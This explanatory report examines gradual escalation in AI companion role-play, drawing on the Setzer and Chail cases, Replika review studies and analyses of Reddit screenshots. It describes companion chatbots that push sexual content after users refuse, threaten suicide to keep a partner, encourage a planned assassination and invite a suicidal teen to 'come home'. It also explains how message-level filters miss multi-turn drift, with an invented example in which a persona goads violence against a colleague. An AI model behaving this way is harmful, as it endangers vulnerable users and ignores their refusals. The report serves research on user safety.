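# Gradual escalation in role-play with AI companions

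## What gradual escalation in companion role-play is

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company, affection or shared storytelling. It usually plays a character with a name, a personality and a past. Much of the talk is role-play, in which the user and the chatbot make up a scene together and each write the part of someone in it. Gradual escalation happens in some of these conversations when a series of replies, each of which looks like an ordinary continuation of the one before, leads to sexual content, violence or encouragement of self-harm that nobody asked for outright.

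The risk drew public attention in late 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, a service on which users make and share characters. She accused the platform of abusing her son sexually and emotionally. Other families also sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the company has since settled the cases. The settlements do not establish what the conversations caused.

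### How a companion app works

A companion app runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. The model keeps no record of its own between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the app's software assembles new text and passes it to the model. That text has to include anything the character is meant to remember about itself or the user.

A companion chatbot follows an instruction, normally hidden from the user, that describes its persona, a character with a fixed name, personality and backstory that the chatbot keeps up over many conversations. On Character.AI, users write these descriptions themselves. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the form that creators fill in. A name and a greeting are compulsory, while a tagline, a description and a "definition" are optional. The greeting usually opens the chat, before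 the user types anything. The service has about 18 million of these characters. Their descriptions record how creators hoped they would behave, but a character may behave quite differently after two hundred turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply).

The software also adds memories from earlier sessions and the most recent part of the conversation. Outsiders cannot easily study these parts inside a commercial service, so Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built their own platform, modelled on Character.AI, for *Beyond Her*. They took 500 popular characters from a third-party directory, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write backstories and typical scenes for them, and used GPT-4.1 to play every character. Each character had a long-term memory, and a search step retrieved material relevant to the current message. Of the 102 participants, all of whom had used companion apps before, 93 rated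 the result at least as good as they had expected. Developers can instead train a model further until it plays one character by default. This makes the portrayal more faithful but takes too much data and computing power for characters that users want to create quickly.

The model's input includes the chatbot's own earlier replies along with the rest of the conversation. If a character turned possessive in turn 12, the model writes turn 13 from a text in which that character is already possessive, so the character is likely to stay that way. The persona description doesn't change as the conversation gets longer.

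This arrangement usually has two protections. Before release, developers train the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. This is called single-turn safety training when each training example puts the whole harmful request into one message. The app may also run a message-level filter, a classifier that scores each message for harmful content without reading the conversation around it. Deng and colleagues instead used a classifier to measure harmful content after the conversations had taken place. They ran 17,305 pairs of message and reply through OpenAI's moderation service to screen for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two of the researchers checked the pairs it flagged.

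Character.AI also screens creators' text for banned keywords, but the check is crude. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose description called it a paedophile and reported it, but it was still on the site several months later.

### Companion apps, general assistants and their users

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI as apps that exist for relationships and role-play. AI companions typically have human-like avatars, personalities that users can adjust, and long-term memory, according to Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025). The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) distinguishes them from general assistants such as ChatGPT by their purpose, describing companions as "designed for attachment, not just engagement".

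Users pay little attention to that line. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, the report of a Stanford workshop, therefore treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The type of product still matters for escalation because it affects how much say the user has over where the story starts. A companion app can supply a ready-made persona and opening line, often written by a stranger, while on a general assistant the user mostly has to set up the character.

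Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on what is counted. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI for some social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. This category is broad and includes using AI for amusement, which 66% of the group had done. Only 17% of the group reported role-play and 9% romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of internet-using adults. Even the role-play share may overstate how many people role-play fiction, because the survey option was "roleplaying various scenarios I might face" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026), which would cover practising for a job interview.

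ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot in this group, at 83%. Only 8% had used Character.AI, and 1% named it as the chatbot they used most. In a survey cited by Axios, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in the US and UK reported some experience of using chatbots for companionship, though under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt any emotional bond.

The dedicated services are still large. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said in a January complaint that Character.AI had over 20 million monthly active users, and Harrison Dupré gives an estimate of 21 million users whose data the company was preparing to sell, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, which is to keep operating.

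The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, and that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time. Those figures do not separate companions from ordinary chatbots.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of these users, 237 donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. These percentages don't show how often role-play escalates, because a session with dark content may have been dark from the first line. People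 willing to donate their chats may also not be typical users.

### The definition

Gradual escalation is movement toward more severe content in small steps, none of which asks outright for the content finally reached. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Each step is a small continuation of the last.
2. The chatbot would probably have refused the end point, or the user would not have welcomed it, had someone requested it at the start.
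3. No one planned it.

Whether a step is small is a matter of judgement, but a researcher can assess it by showing a reader two neighbouring turns and asking whether the later one is surprising. The condition about the end point is easier to test, at least for refusals, by making the final request to the same character in a fresh conversation and checking whether it refuses. The condition about planning excludes a deliberate multi-turn jailbreak, in which the user has decided beforehand what to extract. It also excludes a character whose creator wrote into its definition that it should turn cruel, even if the user didn't know. This condition is the hardest to test because transcripts seldom record what anyone intended, so a researcher who has only the transcript will sometimes have to leave it undecided.

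### Who moves the conversation

Escalation can come from the user, the persona or both. In user-led escalation, the user's messages keep raising the severity and the chatbot goes along. In persona-led escalation, the character introduces the next, stronger element and the user only responds. In mutual escalation, each side adds a little to what the other has just written.

Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adults in Australia, whose accounts include an example, or nearly one, of each. One man repeatedly started sexual conversations with a female character and said he had to be careful about going further because "the system can give you anything". His messages led, and he was also engaged in boundary testing, which means knowingly trying to find out how far a character will go. This puts him close to the edge of the definition, because he knew he was pushing, though he describes no fixed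 goal. Another participant said that characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Here the persona led, and the result was an unwanted crossing, in which a character goes past a limit that the user did not want passed.

A third participant came to vent, but a harsh persona answered antagonistically and its messages grew more toxic. The exchange "fueled" the participant's anger, which carried over and made them blunter with other people. Deng and colleagues classify this account as deliberate boundary testing. Mutual escalation seems a better description, since the participant wanted to vent. But all of these accounts are recollections, and only a turn-by-turn record could show who escalated first.

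An older scheme sorts harms by whether the chatbot was the perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* summarises the study that used it, in which Renwen Zhang and colleagues catalogued harms from Replika in 35,290 conversation excerpts. A chatbot that merely enables a harm in the last excerpt could still have led the conversation toward it for an hour beforehand.

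### Four cases at the edge

Adults who choose to write erotica or horror often want a slow build-up, and they may want an explicit or gruesome ending. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts, and found that some users complained that characters pushed sex and violence too far, while many complained that they got too little. A scene that ends where an adult hoped it would, on a service that permits such content, is not gradual escalation. If the service forbids the content and the model would have refused it at the outset, an unplanned drift into it does meet the definition, even if it hurt nobody. Linthicum reports that participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults.

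A character that is explicit from its first message has not escalated gradually. Public Citizen describes a case close to this in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where a sexualised anime character called Ani began by telling users to sit, relax and take her hands. The developer chose that starting point, and a reviewer can judge it from the opening. The role-play may still escalate afterwards, as when a scene designed to begin with flirtation ends in threats.

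Emotional dependence also grows gradually, and it may do more damage than many violent stories. Zhang and colleagues found that users whose main purpose was companionship reported lower well-being than others (β = −0.48), though the association could run in either direction. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) finds little evidence so far for general causal links between design features and emotional harm. Dependence without harmful content still falls outside the definition. Someone who says good night to a character for the three-hundredth time receives nothing that the chatbot would have withheld on the first night. The definition applies if the character starts threatening to hurt itself whenever the user wants to leave, because the content has then become severe.

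The hardest case is a story about death that turns into the user talking about their own death. The vocabulary may hardly change. A dying knight says he is tired and ready to go, and a few turns later the user says the same about themselves. People do bring such feelings to chatbots; a respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey called AI a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". The definition should be applied to the chatbot's reply rather than the user's disclosure, because a chatbot should not refuse to hear such a disclosure at any point in a conversation. If the character keeps treating death as rest or a noble ending, as the story has, the conversation has escalated, because that reply would have been unacceptable to a person who opened with the same disclosure. If the chatbot drops the fiction and attends to the person, the conversation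 has not escalated.

### An example in eight turns

In the following invented conversation, the user is an adult playing a young soldier. The persona is Maren, a mercenary captain described as fierce, loyal and scornful of cowards.

In turn 1 the user sets a tavern scene in which a rival, Osric, has taken the credit for the soldier's victory. Maren calls it a disgrace and asks what the soldier means to do. In turn 2 the soldier says he wants to shame Osric before the whole company, and Maren agrees, saying that a man who accepts one insult will soon get another. In turn 3 Maren narrates the duel, in which Osric loses and begs for mercy.

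In turn 4 the user remarks that Osric reminds him of someone at work. Maren, still in character, says that every camp has its Osric and asks for the colleague's name. The conversation starts to move from the fiction to the user's life here, though only through an aside and a question. In turn 5 the user names Daniel, who presented the user's project as his own that week. Maren replies that Daniel is Osric without the armour, and from this point the quarrel is about a real person.

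In turn 6 the user says he has hardly slept and wishes he had the soldier's nerve. Maren tells him the duel proved he has it. In turn 7 he mentions that he and Daniel will be the last two in the office tomorrow. Maren replies that Osric stopped laughing once he had no friends around him. In turn 8 the user asks whether she would think less of him for letting it go. She says she would, and that he already knows how to finish it.

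Both the user and Maren contribute to the escalation. The user brought in Daniel and the empty office, while Maren asked for the name, treated the two men as one and made restraint look like cowardice. Nobody planned the result. The user came for a tavern scene, and a captain who despises cowards suits a war story. If he had opened by asking Maren to urge him to attack a colleague, a model with ordinary safety training would probably have refused.

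No single message shows this. A message-level filter would be most likely to flag the duel in turn 3, which is the most violent message but is harmless. Daniel's name first appears with an ordinary complaint about a colleague, and turn 7 opens with a remark about office hours. Maren's last reply is the dangerous one, but it mentions no weapon, injury or victim. A reader needs the duel from turn 3, the name from turn 5 and the empty office from turn 7 to understand that "finish it" now means violence against Daniel.

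## What users report and what single cases record

The conversation with Maren is complete because it is invented. Real conversations of this kind usually come to light when a user writes an angry review or talks to an interviewer, or when a parent or the police search a phone. These accounts are the best evidence of what an unwanted crossing is like for the user. They are weaker evidence of how the conversation got there, because someone who complains is likely to report the message that upset them and leave out the messages that led to it.

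### Sexual turns that users did not want

The largest body of complaints is about Replika, an app in which each user customises a single companion. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language Replika reviews posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short reviews and any longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), then used a program that detects tone to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800. Apart from a trial sample of 500, nobody read the reviews the model had not flagged, so the true number is probably higher.

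In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), the chatbot continued its sexual behaviour after the user had shown discomfort. Users wrote that they had said no, mentioned a partner, or downvoted the messages. In 85 reviews, users reported that the app's own controls failed. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid advances but still received them. These reports are good evidence that the persona can lead the escalation, since the users had clearly signalled that they didn't want it.

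Persistence is different from gradual escalation. In 79 reviews the trouble started almost at once, and one user was offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. In 93 reviews users said the character flirted and the app then asked them to pay for more, which looks more like a sales method than an accident.

The timing also suggests that product decisions played a part. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. They peaked in December, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies, and fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in response to an order from Italy's data protection authority. Even at the peak, they made up only 2.97% of the month's reviews.

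Some of the 800 reviews surely describe gradual escalation, but the study can't show how many. In 317 of them, the complaint was too vague to classify. To save money on the model, the researchers also excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, which had the most room to explain how a conversation had developed.

Many reviewers were disgusted or angry at the behaviour. Some reported panic attacks or lost sleep, and one who had installed the app to help with anxiety wrote that they were crying. In 39 reviews the writer had expected a platonic companion, and in 24 the sexual behaviour had spoiled the support the user came for.

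Interviews give more of the sequence of events. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for about an hour each (not the same 16 whom Deng and colleagues interviewed). All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman said that her companion turned every topic into something sexual. When she objected, it replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another was describing a dinner when her character began making suggestive remarks. She told it to stop, and it apologised but then started again. This may be because its earlier suggestive lines were probably still in the model's input, though Chen and Hiniker did not examine the software.

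On Character.AI, too, Kieserman and colleagues found a small group of Reddit users who objected to sudden sexual or romantic turns. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Others said characters flirted during role-play about parents and children, and one posted a screenshot of a coercive scene with a warning for survivors of sexual assault. But the researchers call complaints about too little sexual content "far more common". Those users were annoyed that filters cut off scenes they wanted.

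They give no counts for either complaint because they read the posts to find the range of experiences, not to measure how common each one was. Their sample also leans toward addiction, since 830 of the 2,078 posts came from a search for discussions of it. The balance of complaints depends on what each company was doing at the time, so a different year might have produced a different majority on either app. Character.AI had spent the previous few years tightening its filters, whereas the Replika complaints peaked while that company was adding erotic features.

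### Affection that becomes control

Companions can also escalate the relationship itself. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked for an essay, the chatbot ended it by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another participant set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion wrote itself into his bed. He described this as flirtation and did not complain, so escalation led by the persona is not always unwelcome.

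The most serious account came from a 21-year-old woman who had a relationship of three to six months with a Character.AI persona. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later told her that she looked like an idiot or was overreacting. When she mentioned wearing a dress to a party, he told her to change. When she eventually tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself if she left. She knew he was not real, but the threat "scared me a lot" and put her off trying another AI relationship.

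Taken by itself, this looks very much like gradual escalation, because the threat would have been unwelcome on the first day and the earlier steps were small enough that she stayed. But another user had based the character on a man with a mental illness from a novel she didn't know. If the creator had written that man's possessiveness and despair into the character's definition, the case would not count as gradual escalation.

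A Character.AI persona that acts jealous may have been written that way. Among the 1,468 most popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined, 18% had descriptions involving an obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment, and 22% had descriptions involving violence or abuse. In a random sample of 1,000 characters, the figures were 9% and 12%. Creators used words such as "jealous" and "overprotective", and some promised that the character would kill for the user. A researcher who wants to know whether a persona drifted into jealousy has to read its definition as well as the chat.

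Other participants felt obliged to look after their companions. One woman swore every morning that she loved her companion, which kept asking whether she meant it. Another, who had decided to delete the app after an exam, said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Such attachment helps explain why a user might still be using the app when the content becomes worse, though it is not itself escalation.

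Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. They have some support for this, including a participant who used up her free messages faster when she argued with her companion and then had to pay for more. But their evidence consists of what the chatbots wrote and how people experienced it. Several participants had made companions out of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. A clingy reply from one of these might come from a design decision, the love stories in the model's training text or the way the user set up the character, and the researchers cannot tell which from interviews.

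### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

Hilliard (2023), the judge who sentenced Chail, set out the order of events in *R v Chail*. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for several police and military jobs that spring, some to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for the royal Christmas at Sandringham, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December. The table gives the main exchanges in the judge's account.

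| December 2021 | Chail's message | Sarai's message |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Says he is an assassin and asks whether Sarai still loves him | Reply missing from the judge's account |
| 9th | Asks what kind of role-play Sarai means | Has raised role-play and now suggests a romantic one |
| 11th | Expects to die once he achieves his purpose | Wants to prevent that and says his purpose is to live |
| 13th | Asks whether he is mad, delusional or insecure | Does not think so |
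| 17th | Says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen | Reply missing from the judge's account |
| 18th–19th | Asks whether Sarai's love is only programming | Says it is a robot, then that their love is real |
| 22nd | Asks about going after his target earlier than planned | Reassures him that this would be all right |
| 24th | Says he will die tomorrow | Would never let that happen, but agrees they will be united in death |

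The Humanist Discussion Group's *what chatbots chat you into* supplies the reply missing on the 17th. It quotes an essay by James Vincent in the *London Review of Books*, according to which Sarai answered "That's very wise" and then assured Chail that he would be able to do it. This exchange alone would suggest that the character had urged him on throughout, even though the exchange on the 11th, read alone, would make it seem to have tried to save him.

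Chail led most of the escalation. He introduced the assassin, the target and his own death, and Sarai mostly agreed with what he had just said, except when he talked about dying. Sarai proposed romantic role-play, but Chail had asked four days earlier whether it still loved him, so the proposal did not begin the romance. The most important missing reply is the one from the 5th, the fourth day. If Sarai accepted an assassin without hesitation that day, the case is an example of early agreement more than of gradual escalation, because the chatbot had little resistance left to overcome.

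Even with that reply, the public would have only a small part of the conversation. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, or over 200 a day. The prosecution highlighted some of these messages and shared them with journalists. The judge's account draws on ten dates and usually gives one or two exchanges for each.

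Chail already had the plan and the weapon when he installed the app, but the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve. The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but two of them, one instructed by the prosecution, described the chatbot's influence similarly. Dr Brown thought Chail's loneliness and depression had left him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

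Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Two months later, Chail told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this, and the message of 11 December confirms that Sarai had written something similar. But Chail also described seeing and hearing a woman called Sarai outside the app, and he continued to do so in hospital, so the message log could not contain everything he believed Sarai had told him.

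### Sewell Setzer and "coming home"

Sewell Setzer's case is closer to the definition of gradual escalation, and the surviving messages cover a much longer period. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reconstructs the case from recovered chats, Setzer's journal and interviews with his mother.

Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his 14th birthday. In one of his early chats, a teacher character told him off for behaving badly in class, and he asked for a second chance. The character then brought up punishment, and when he asked what that meant, the character turned the scene sexual. The character escalated the scene and the boy responded, although Barron does not report whether the character's creator had written it to behave that way.

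By the summer he was talking almost daily to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. These chats were often sexual from the first lines. In September he told a different character, presented as a therapist, that he might kill himself. The character asked him not to and suggested he talk to family or friends, or contact a suicide hotline. He answered that it didn't understand.

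Late in 2023 he began telling the Daenerys character that he was coming home to her. It asked him to get there as quickly as possible and added, "Just … come home." The conversation soon went back to romance. That winter he also told the character directly that he thought about killing himself. It expressed dismay and asked him why and whether he had a plan. A few minutes later they returned to sexual role-play.

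In February 2024, his parents confiscated his phone after trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he would "shift" to the world of the story, where Daenerys was waiting for him. On 28 February (the date given in the family's lawsuit, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*), he had the phone again and promised the character he would come home. It asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now. "Please do, my sweet king," it replied. He died by suicide moments later. The police found this conversation open on the phone.

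According to Barron, the character tried to dissuade Setzer when he used words such as "suicide", but encouraged him when he wrote that he was trying to get to her. A former Google employee described a similar problem to Barron from his work on Meena, an earlier chatbot whose lead engineers went on to found Character.AI. The team could get Meena to respond properly to open talk of suicide, but depressed people often speak indirectly, and that was much harder to handle. The pattern in Setzer's chats comes from excerpts, though, and nobody had varied the wording to see what difference it made.

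The case is unusual because the character's language hardly became more severe. Its invitation in February was nearly the same as the one in late 2023. Over those months, "home" had come to mean death for the boy, while in the character's replies it could still be an ordinary line from a romance. Some evidence of this change was in his journal, which the chatbot never received. But he had told the same character that he wanted to die, so anyone who read the whole conversation would have had good reason to be alarmed by the last exchange.

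Setzer's mother recovered only some of his exchanges, and Barron prints a selection of those, many without exact dates or the turns around them. He does not report how much of the winter's talk about suicide was still in the model's input on the last day. So it is unclear whether the app had dropped the messages that made the danger plain or the model still had them and failed to use them in its final reply, and these failures call for different remedies.

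Readers of such a log also need to know who wrote each line. Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies and marked the changed ones as edited, according to Michigan Public (2024). If a copied transcript loses this mark, readers could mistake a user's words for the chatbot's.

His mother's lawsuit alleged that the chatbots caused his death. The chats show that a character encouraged him to "come home" immediately before he died, but not whether he would have lived without that encouragement. He was lonely and in trouble at school, and he had lost access to the character a few days before. His mother came to believe that taking his phone had left him grieving for Daenerys. If she is right, his attachment mattered at least as much as anything the character wrote.

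### Selection, memory and hindsight

All of these accounts reached the public because something went wrong. The Replika study included only negative reviews. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached some people because they had already posted about their experiences. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries found by searching for terms such as "addiction" and "obsession". They identified escapist role-play as one of three types of addiction, and sexual content came up in multiple accounts. But their search would have missed anyone who played the same stories and felt fine about it.

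Individual cases are a more selective sample, since the public usually hears of them after a death or an arrest. In CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta allege that Character.AI personas did not respond adequately to her pleas for help and often behaved like a predator. Her family examined her chats because she had died. There is no public record when a teenager has a similar conversation, feels uneasy and closes the app, or when a character talks a teenager out of hurting themselves.

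For this reason, none of these sources can show how often escalation happens. The 800 confirmed complaints about Replika come to about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but that is not the share of users who had the experience. Most people never review an app, and angry users may be more likely to write a review than contented ones. Other users may have put up with the behaviour or been too embarrassed to mention it. The reviews can't show which effect is larger.

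Memory also introduces errors. Chail wrote in his journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and the court accepted that he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. In hospital he said he had made everything sound "bigger than it was". Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence before deciding which of Chail's accounts to believe, which is much more evidence than a researcher gets from a one-hour interview or a two-line review.

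Ordinary users may also forget their own part in the escalation. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Reddit users blamed the person complaining and asked what that person had done to make the character behave that way. The question is unfair to someone who said "stop" and was ignored, but reasonable when the escalation was mutual. Chat excerpts are only a partial check on users' accounts, because Chen and Hiniker's participants chose which ones to share.

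Knowing how a case ended can also change how people retell it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) reports of Setzer that "at no stage did the AI character de-escalate the situation". The messages that Barron published contradict this, since the character objected when the boy spoke openly of suicide. Its objections were brief and it soon went back to the role-play, so they may have done him little good. But leaving them out makes it seem that the character always encouraged suicide. A safeguard built to detect that pattern would miss this case, because the character opposed suicide in plain words while encouraging it in the language of the story.

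Hindsight also affects how people judge the earlier steps. Someone who knows about Setzer's death will find "come home" alarming the first time it appears. To judge fairly whether the danger was visible at the time, a researcher would have to show the whole conversation, in order, to readers who did not know how it ended.

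## What records of real conversations show

Hardly anyone outside the companies that run AI companions can see whole conversations with them, especially those that ended harmlessly. Researchers have instead studied what users post publicly, mostly screenshots on Reddit, and chats that volunteers share. Screenshots are plentiful but show only a few messages each. The volunteers' chats are much longer, but the volunteers know that a stranger will read them.

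### Screenshots from Reddit

For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected the images that people attached to posts in nine Reddit forums about AI companions between January 2022 and December 2023. Of 107,033 images, 39,554 contained screenshots of chats. An AI model transcribed 216,345 messages from these screenshots and marked each as the user's or the chatbot's. The median dialogue had five messages, or two to three turns.

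The researchers then ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores each message from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. They looked at sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm, and counted any score above 0.5 as a "spike". Of the dialogues, 26.78% contained at least one spike.

Chu and colleagues call this content "extremely harmful", but the score is the classifier's estimate of how likely a message is to belong to a category, which reflects confidence more than severity. An obvious cartoon murder can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. In one of their examples of violence, a user says they have murdered the character's whole family, and the character calls them a monster.

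The 26.78% is also a share of what people chose to post. Three of the nine forums exist for uncensored chat, though they supplied only about 9% of the images. More generally, people post chats because they find them funny or shocking. When Chu and colleagues grouped the comments under flagged posts by theme, humour and entertainment made up a quarter of the themes. They acknowledge that their collection has too many extreme exchanges to represent ordinary use.

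They also looked at how the chatbot replied after a user's message spiked. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into five kinds, including refusing, scolding the user and playing along. Chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones. They politely refused fewer than 10%. For self-harm messages, about 12% of the replies were polite refusals and about 27% were incoherent or gave no answer. One chatbot replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote that they would try to end their life that night.

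These shares are rough. Two people labelled 100 of the replies by hand, and GPT-4.1 had labelled 61.3% of them correctly, so the true figures could be well above or below the published ones. Playing along also covers very different behaviour. A villain who returns a sword blow is giving the user the fight they came for, but it is worse for a chatbot to say "I totally agree" to a user who finds it funny to laugh at minorities.

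A further test compared each user message with the reply to it. When a user's sexual-content score was one point higher, the chatbot's score in reply was about 0.21 higher on average. The difference was 0.17 for violence, 0.12 for harassment and 0.05 for self-harm. This is good evidence that chatbots respond in kind, and Chu and colleagues describe it as active reinforcement of harmful language. But these averages are not evidence of persona-led escalation, in which the character goes further than the user did.

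Some messages labelled as harassment may not be aimed at the chatbot. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 223 user messages to general chatbots that OpenAI's moderation labels marked as harassment or hate but the researchers' own list of abusive phrases had missed. An AI judge classified only 8.1% as aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke.

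### Who crossed the line first

Chu and colleagues conclude that "users overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue". They base this on counts of who wrote the first spike, meaning the first message in each screenshot to score above 0.5 for a given harm. The table adds up their counts for the first four messages.

| Harm | Message 1: user | Message 1: chatbot | Messages 2–4: user | Messages 2–4: chatbot | All four: user | All four: chatbot |
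|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 | 164 | 70 |

The conclusion holds only for the first message, where users lead on every kind of harm. In the next three messages, chatbots lead on every kind except self-harm. Across all four messages, the two tie on sexual content, and chatbots lead by a wide margin on violence and harassment.

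Chatbots also wrote more of the messages, about 55% of the collection. They wrote 53% of the first spikes (5,580 of 10,435), so overall neither side wrote the first spike much more often than its share of the messages would predict. Self-harm was the only topic on which users clearly wrote the first spike more often than chatbots, which would be expected if many of those messages were people talking about their own distress.

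Even the corrected count can't show whether the user or the character started the escalation, because a screenshot begins wherever the user chose to begin it, or with whatever fitted on the phone's screen. If the first message is sexual, either of them may have spent the previous hour leading up to it. For example, a screenshot of the last five messages of the conversation with Maren would leave out the duel.

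Transcribing the screenshots also introduced errors. In a hand-checked sample, about 11% of the speaker labels were wrong, enough to make a difference of six messages meaningless.

The first to cross the threshold may also not be the one who escalated most. Suppose a user's messages rise from a score of 0.1 to 0.45 over an hour, and the character then writes one that scores 0.52. The character counts as the initiator, although the user did most of the escalating. When both escalate, who crosses 0.5 first may be nearly a matter of luck.

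### The chatbot's part in the harm

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of Replika harms mentioned earlier, covered a longer period on a single app. By the paper's own count, the researchers collected 35,390 excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users posted to Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. They read each excerpt alongside the user's post about it, which often showed how the user had taken the exchange.

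Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour. GPT-4o then labelled the rest. Altogether, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) were labelled as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. The researchers had found it in only 454 of their 2,000 (22.7%), so GPT-4o probably flagged too many.

The collection uses "harmful" broadly. The label covers a chatbot calling the French Open a golf tournament, and one changing the subject when a user says their daughter is being bullied. The categories closest to gradual escalation are sexual misconduct (1,678 excerpts), physical aggression (825) and self-harm or suicide (304), which together make up about 8% of the collection.

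The study's more useful contribution is a way of describing the chatbot's part in the harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues ask who began the harmful behaviour, and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged it. This gives four roles:

- A **perpetrator** begins the harm and carries it out, as when Replika told a user out of nowhere that they were a failure.
- An **instigator** brings up something harmful and makes it sound normal or attractive, but leaves the user to act on it. Replika did this when it volunteered that it liked to smoke and had always thought it was cool.
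- A **facilitator** joins in with something the user began. One user passed Replika a joint in a role-play and Replika passed more back.
- An **enabler** encourages what the user began or lets it pass. When one user spoke of jumping off a tall building, Replika replied with enthusiasm.

These roles help in deciding who was responsible for a particular exchange, but they are less useful for a sequence of exchanges, because whoever begins an excerpt may not take its worst step. In one role-play, Replika came back with beer and cocaine. The user then narrated dying of an overdose, and Replika took off the user's sunglasses and drove away. Zhang, Li and colleagues count Replika as the instigator, which is fair because it introduced the drugs, but the user introduced the death, so both escalated the role-play.

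Other examples escalate abruptly. One user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika answered by describing a shooting followed by sexual violence. The user replied, "What???!!!!" They plainly didn't want this, but there was no gradual build-up in the part of the conversation they posted.

In a popular forum challenge, users gave Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. Some reported that it used the weapon to kill. Although Replika carried out the violence, these scenes are boundary testing because the users set them up as tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues give examples of the four roles but do not count how often each occurs, so the study can't show whether Replika more often began the harm or went along with it.

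### Two weeks of companion use in Australia

Deng and colleagues ran the platform themselves, so they had every message in order. Their interviews with 16 other users had helped them decide what to look for.

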